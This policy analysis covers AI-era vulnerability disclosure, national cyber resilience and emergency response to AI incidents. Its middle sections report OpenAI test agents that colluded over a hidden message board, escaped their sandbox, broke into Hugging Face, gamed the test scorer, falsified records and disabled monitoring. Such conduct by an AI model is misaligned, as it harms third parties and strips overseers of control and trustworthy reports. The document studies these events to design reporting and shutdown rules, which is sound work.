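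A government that hears about every flaw early could warn hospitals and press slow suppliers, but it could also exploit the flaws itself. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces how the ministry's reports reach bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency. The evidence shows that spies have an opportunity to exploit the flaws, but not how often they do.

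The Log4j flaw tested the system in its first few months. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and reported it to the volunteers who could fix it, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. Chinese media then reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Other engineers could reasonably conclude that they should tell the state first, or that looking for flaws in foreign software is not worth the trouble.

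### Estonia

Raieste and colleagues wrote their doctrine for states in general, drawing on Estonia's experience since 2007, when it suffered the first national-scale cyberattack. They begin by asking which services a country cannot lose, and call these the Minimum Viable State. However politically important a service is, it belongs there only if losing it would directly threaten something like life, public order or the payment system within minutes or hours, and if it cannot acceptably run at a reduced level.

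| Tier | Examples | How long the country can cope without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Identity registers, power and water control, core payments, hospital and emergency-line systems | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, transport, the wider health system | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small businesses, local government offices | Longer, within limits |

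Every service in the top tier would have an independent audit, a list of its suppliers, and a fallback that staff have practised. A regulator could order an unsafe system to switch to its fallback, as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, and a court could review the order afterwards.

This works only if the top-tier list is short. Suppose a country has enough inspectors for 200 audits a year. With 100 systems on the list, each gets two audits a year. If every ministry gets its preferred systems added and the list grows to 1,000, each gets one audit every five years. The doctrine therefore recommends a legal cap on the list's length, but does not suggest a number.

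Raieste and colleagues also separate systems that engineers can repair quickly, such as browsers, from those they often can't, such as medical devices and industrial controllers. For the second group, the plan relies more on containing the damage. This suits the hospital's pumps, because a 43-day wait for a patch is much less dangerous if nurses can set doses by hand and the pumps can work without a network connection.

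In 2017, a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards forced the country to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 cards. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were. This one good outcome is encouraging, but the doctrine is only a set of recommendations with no budget, and nobody has yet measured whether it shortens repairs or outages.

### What is hard to copy

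Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so one national team can plausibly know every operator in the top tier. The United States has thousands of hospitals, with many kinds of owner and 50 state governments overseeing them, but it could still copy the method one state at a time. Estonia's reliance on a national digital identity would be harder to copy in a country such as Britain, which repealed its identity card law in 2010 after a long political fight.

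Small countries are at a disadvantage when skills are rare. Raieste and colleagues doubt that any single country can sustain specialists in testing new AI systems for misuse, and want allies to share these specialists. They also suggest keeping a second copy of the most important registers in a friendly country.

China's two-day rule depends on a state that can punish companies with little fear of lawsuits or a hostile press. A democracy could pass the same rule, but researchers who distrusted the government might publish flaws anonymously or stop reporting them. The EU's rules depend on a market too large for most manufacturers to abandon. Estonia benefits from that market's size as a member, while Britain has to persuade companies that its smaller market is worth the paperwork.

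### Where borders get in the way

Most countries run much the same software, and one person anywhere can find a flaw that affects all of them. In October 2026 researchers using an American company's AI tools found a flaw in the web language PHP. Finnish researchers and Google researchers independently found Heartbleed, and a Chinese engineer found the Log4j flaw. An American clearinghouse that accepted reports only from Americans would have missed the Log4j report.

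Secrecy rules make the exchange harder. China's rules limit what researchers can send abroad. Britain's Bill would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That would leave out Japan, even though Japanese and British agencies helped CISA write its July 2026 guidance on disclosure. Some restriction is reasonable because an incident report can show an attacker which defences failed, but Japanese companies make a lot of the equipment that British hospitals and factories use.

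The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand coordinate through their intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes. In June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies urged leaders to assess their risks, get basic security right, give security staff authority and resources, and stay engaged as the advice changed. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre added that organisations should expect many more vulnerabilities and some successful breaches.

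The call is good advice, and it matters that five governments agreed on the problem. But it includes no shared deadline, funding or duty to repair anything, so a hospital director who reads that security staff need resources still has to find the money to hire another technician.

### Open-weight models

A government can ask a company to delay or restrict a closed model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long defenders have before open models catch up. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap was six to ten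 months.

Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task but complied after they asked again a few times. A long run of the network attack using DeepSeek cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for the closed models.

AISI warns that the simulated networks had no active defenders, and that open models may not repeat the large jump Mythos made in April 2026. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported that the length of hacking tasks closed models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Even if open models stay four to seven months behind, then, they are improving at the same rate.

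That gap is much shorter than the time repairs take. In November maintainers had 4,458 unpatched reports from Anthropic and had been producing about 23 patches a week. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the list, even if no more reports arrived. To finish within four to seven months, they would need to produce roughly 150 to 260 patches a week. Some reports will turn out not to need a patch, but far too few for the current pace to be enough.

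In the United States, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on 20 November about a different danger, American companies' growing dependence on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, their examples of such companies included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

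The case for keeping these models out of a power station is fairly strong, because a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when triggered. The same worry applies to any downloaded model whose training nobody has checked, wherever it comes from. A ban on use by federal contractors also does nothing about misuse, since a criminal who wants to attack a hospital can still download the model.

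An open model also gives its users some independence. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending records to the developer, and nobody else can switch it off. Companies that relied on Anthropic's Fable had no such protection in June, when American export controls took the model offline for weeks. For a country without a leading developer, a Chinese model that it can inspect and keep may look safer in some ways than an American one that Washington can withdraw.

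### When governments keep the flaws

Governments also find and buy flaws, and sometimes keep them to spy on other countries. The best-known case involves a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency reportedly kept for more than five years. Somebody stole the agency's method for exploiting it and published it in 2017, after Microsoft had released a patch in March. In May, attackers used the method to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

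The hospitals had two months to install the patch before the attack, so slow repair was partly to blame. If the agency had told Microsoft when it found the flaw, the hospitals would have had years. WannaCry also shows that public ownership doesn't guarantee fast repairs, since England's hospital trusts are part of a national health service.

The United States and Britain each have a formal process in which officials weigh the intelligence value of a flaw against the danger of leaving it open. Both governments say they disclose most of the flaws they find, but the public can't check this, and neither process binds any other country.

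Better AI tools weaken the case for keeping software flaws secret. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a typical secret stockpile each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else will find a given flaw within five years is about 25 percent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 30 percent, the chance would be 83 percent. Anthropic's report of more frequent rediscovery suggests that the rate has risen.

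Disclosing flaws also weakens a country's rivals when they hold some of the same ones. If an agency discloses 100 flaws and a rival secretly holds 40 of them, the rival can no longer use those 40 against anyone who installs the patches. This overlap weakens the usual argument for keeping flaws secret, which is that a country would disarm itself while its rivals kept their own stocks.

### Does national framing feed rivalry?

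Critics of national plans for AI worry that governments will treat a shared danger as a contest. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talking about a race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make it harder for rival countries to hold discussions. The worry is plausible because whole-of-nation language entered AI policy through appeals to match China.

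Flaws in shared software show how the harm could arise. Suppose two rival countries each find 100 different flaws in programs that both of them use. If both report every flaw to the software makers, all 200 can be fixed. If each holds back 30 to use against the other, 60 remain in both countries' hospitals, and each government knows about only the 30 it kept secret.

The case for a national approach is that a country has to be able to protect itself before it can help anyone else. Only a national government can regulate its hospitals or pay for their technicians. When the US government shut out foreign testers, Britain had an institute whose work was worth bargaining for, while a country with no experts would have had little to offer. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warned that nations that fail to master AI risk losing control of their security, according to *Britain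 must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. She called for Britain to work with allies and support British companies.

In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports a similar argument that Britain must rely less on foreign technology. Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, describes late amendments to the British Bill that would also let ministers restrict risky suppliers.

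The reply is convincing for defensive work. A third technician at a British hospital threatens nobody in China, and a patch for a free software library protects both countries. It is less convincing for secret stockpiles of software flaws or a race to build the strongest model, where one country's added security can make another less secure. Restrictions on suppliers fall between the two. They can remove a weakness, but they also invite retaliation and can leave a hospital with fewer products to choose from.

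Countries don't have to finish building national capacity before they start cooperating. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants new domestic laws and is also asking how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. As a modest first step, countries could promise to report flaws in hospital and water systems to the makers instead of keeping them. No country could inspect another's secret stockpile to check that it had kept the promise. But if searchers keep finding the same flaws, countries would also gain less by breaking the promise.

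## Who takes charge when an AI system causes an emergency?

No country seems to have settled who takes charge when an AI system causes an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and nine days passed before the two companies worked out whose agents they were. The best arrangement would probably make developers responsible for stopping their own agents, leave victims in charge of their own systems, and have one national agency warn everyone else. California requires developers to report some AI incidents, but its law may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

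### How agents differ from human attackers

Agents can work faster than the people responding to them. At Hugging Face they took about 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most failed, but that the agents quickly replaced each failed approach with another. Reviewing every action for one minute would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. Britain's Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments have prepared for.

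The developer may also hold the only evidence of what went wrong. A victim can see what the agents did to its computers, but not which model they used or what task they were trying to complete. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that governments can't coordinate a response to threats they can't see.

The attack may also be unintended. Police look for a culprit and diplomats try to deter hostile states, but neither approach works on agents that are trying to pass a test. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lack of intent can make the response easier, because the developer wants to stop the agents as much as the victim does.

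### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

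Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline |
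| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert, which at first seems unrelated |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the connection |
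| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Coordination first failed inside OpenAI. Its staff had seen the message board weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Coordinated disclosure worked better. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the server software, about a flaw its agents had exploited. OpenAI knew where to send that report, but it had no equally familiar route for warning other companies that its agents had begun to cooperate on attacks.

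Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion, using AI to pick out suspicious activity. However, one agent had been in its system for about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when the company's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready. A rural hospital with two technicians probably won't have one, so a contractor or a national agency would need to keep one ready for it.

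On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had that name on 16 July, the companies might have identified the agents several days earlier through a shared emergency contact. The break-in at Hugging Face was over by then, but an earlier shutdown could have prevented agents from gaining control of more of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July.

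### What could outsiders find out?

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents, so investigators can't assume that a developer's records are accurate.

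The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, far more than outsiders usually see. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Its response was also outside their remit, so they could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but could not assess the decision to let the test continue in June. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every important removal.

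Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but what they acknowledge is a good argument for having investigators who can act without a company's invitation. After the incident, METR urged AI companies to log such events and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, The Decoder reported.

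California tried to compel OpenAI to provide information. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and then subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

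The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It seeks changes to the company's practices, repayment of money that others lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has decided the case yet.

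### What must developers report?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The public can send reports too. The law also protects employees who assess these risks and warn others about them, CalMatters (2025) reported.

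The definition leaves a surprising gap. Another law firm, O’Melveny, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The California State Assembly describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
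- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so losing control of the agents would not have been enough to require a report. The deception category fits better, because some agents falsified their records. But they did so mainly to fool the test's automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts.

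The deadline is also slow for incidents involving agents. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI discovered the compromised server on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The EU's 24-hour warnings about exploited flaws would come sooner, but they might not reveal that a developer had lost control of its agents.

A law on near misses could require a report whenever agents escape a test environment, even if they harm nobody. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had a reportable incident before the attack. Aviation's confidential reporting system is a precedent.

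### When should staff stop a test?

A report comes too late if nobody acts on the first alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether the activity on 27 June justified stopping the test. If there had been an agreed trigger for stopping it, such as agents sending one another forbidden messages, they would have stopped it two weeks before the break-in.

Such a trigger would sometimes stop harmless tests. Suppose each stoppage costs $20,000 and an escape would cost $2 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 percent, so the developer should accept many false alarms. If a stoppage cost $500,000, the chance would have to exceed 25 percent. Developers can therefore use much stricter triggers if they design tests that staff can pause and restart cheaply.

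Companies also need to know whom to call. Chatham House recommends emergency channels between companies and governments, and among companies. The contacts should include cloud companies and operators of essential services as well as AI developers. A general email address is not enough, because agents can act outside working hours. Hugging Face said the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

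Joint exercises can test whether these arrangements work. The organisers could stage a break-in on a Saturday night and time how long the victim takes to reach someone at the developer who has authority to stop the agents. They could also ask the victim to analyse the attack with its usual AI tools. Hugging Face discovered during a real attack that commercial models would refuse to help, which an exercise might have revealed earlier.

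### Sharing response plans in advance

An organisation's plan can be good and still fail when others carry out theirs. Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry, to be run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for each one. Each organisation would state what signal would make it act, what it would do, and what staff or money it had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

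Suppose the scenario is that agents escape from a developer's test and start breaking into other organisations. A hospital uses the same model to process drug orders. Three organisations file these plans:

| Organisation | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Evidence that its agents have escaped | Switch off the model within 1 hour and tell the cyber agency within 4 |
| Cyber agency | A report from a victim | Warn essential services within 2 hours |
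| Hospital | A warning from the agency | Move drug orders to paper, which takes 3 hours |

Each plan seems reasonable alone, but they work badly together. If the first victim takes 48 hours to notice and report the break-in, the agency issues its warning after 50 hours, even though the developer reported the escape to it after four. The hospital loses its ordering system after one hour, with no warning and no paper backup ready.

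Two changes would fix most of this. The agency could act on the developer's report and issue its warning by hour 6. The developer could stop its tests immediately but give hospitals three hours' notice before switching off their service, unless the hospitals' own agents were also misbehaving. Neither change requires new technology, but somebody has to compare the three plans before the emergency.

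An organisation that files a plan may still be unable or unwilling to carry it out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts, access to public computing or lighter regulation. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their chosen signal occurred. But a developer could protect its money by choosing a signal that almost never occurs, so the reviewers would need to reject such plans.

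Mengesha also warns that participants could mistake filed plans for real preparation, or that companies could influence the choice of scenarios. Regular exercises would help with the first problem, and a panel with rotating members might help with the second. The registry could start with a few scenarios and willing participants. That would leave out some organisations, but participants would know what to expect from one another.

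### Who can order a system stopped?

Several organisations can stop an agent, but each can stop only some of its activity.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every use of a model on its own servers | Cuts off customers who depend on the model |
| Cloud company | Agents running on its computers | May not know which agents are dangerous |
| Hospital or other user | Its own agents and their access to its systems | Protects only that user |
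| Government | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | Needs evidence and legal authority, and may get the decision wrong |

The developer should usually act first because it knows most about the model and can stop it fastest. But even a willing developer may struggle to find every copy. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. No one can shut down every copy of an open-weight model centrally, so cloud companies and users matter more in those cases.

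A government needs its own power to act when a developer refuses to, disagrees about the danger or can't be reached. A California bill would have required a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. SB 53, which replaced it, relies on transparency instead. When the federal government took Anthropic's models offline in June, it had no agreed threshold for doing so.

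Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. These powers could include temporary limits on a system's operation or a complete shutdown. For example, an official could order a developer to cut its agents off from the internet for 72 hours, after which a court would have to approve any extension. Keeping the order short reduces the harm if it is a mistake, and a partial restriction could let a hospital keep using the model to read its own records.

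### What Britain is preparing

Britain has started work on several of these arrangements. The Cabinet Office announced in October that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers are considering near-miss reporting, as well as whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill or the wider rules to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control.

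Pairing the two bodies is sensible because one knows cyber emergencies and the other knows advanced models. Ministers have promised to work out the details with MPs, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. They still need to decide who would lead during an emergency and who could order a foreign developer to stop a model. Until then, a British hospital can disconnect an agent that behaves strangely, but may depend on the developer's goodwill to find out why it did so.

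### Would reporting do more harm than good?

Companies may worry that their reports will become evidence against them. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so the case does not show that silence would have been safer.

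Suppose reporting a near miss raises a company's chance of a $10 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, for an expected cost of $1 million. If the fine for hiding the incident is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 30 percent, staying silent has an expected cost of only $300,000. A law that kept the report itself out of court might cut the added chance of a lawsuit to one percentage point. Reporting would then have an expected cost of $100,000, so the company would do better to report.

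Such protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. Hugging Face, for example, should still be able to sue using its own records. A company should lose the protection if it lies or leaves out important facts. Without these limits, a careless developer could avoid paying for the damage it causes by reporting every incident.

Agencies might also receive more reports than they could read. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year and each report took two days to review, the agencies would need about four analysts. They could afford that, but they would need many more if companies filed a separate report for every agent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face should therefore count as one incident. Developers could also report minor escapes in a monthly summary and call the agency only when agents reach someone else's systems.

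Reports can also expose trade secrets or teach attackers new methods. According to Goodwin, California officials must consider these risks when they share a report with other parts of government, and from 2027 the state will publish only combined, anonymous information about incidents. Readers may still be able to tell which company was involved, because only a few build the most advanced models. Combined, anonymous information also doesn't help a hospital that needs to know today which agent to disconnect.

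Developers could instead send two reports. A short warning would name the affected product and the protective steps, and the agency would pass it on at once. A confidential report would contain the technical details, which the agency could publish after engineers had fixed the flaws.
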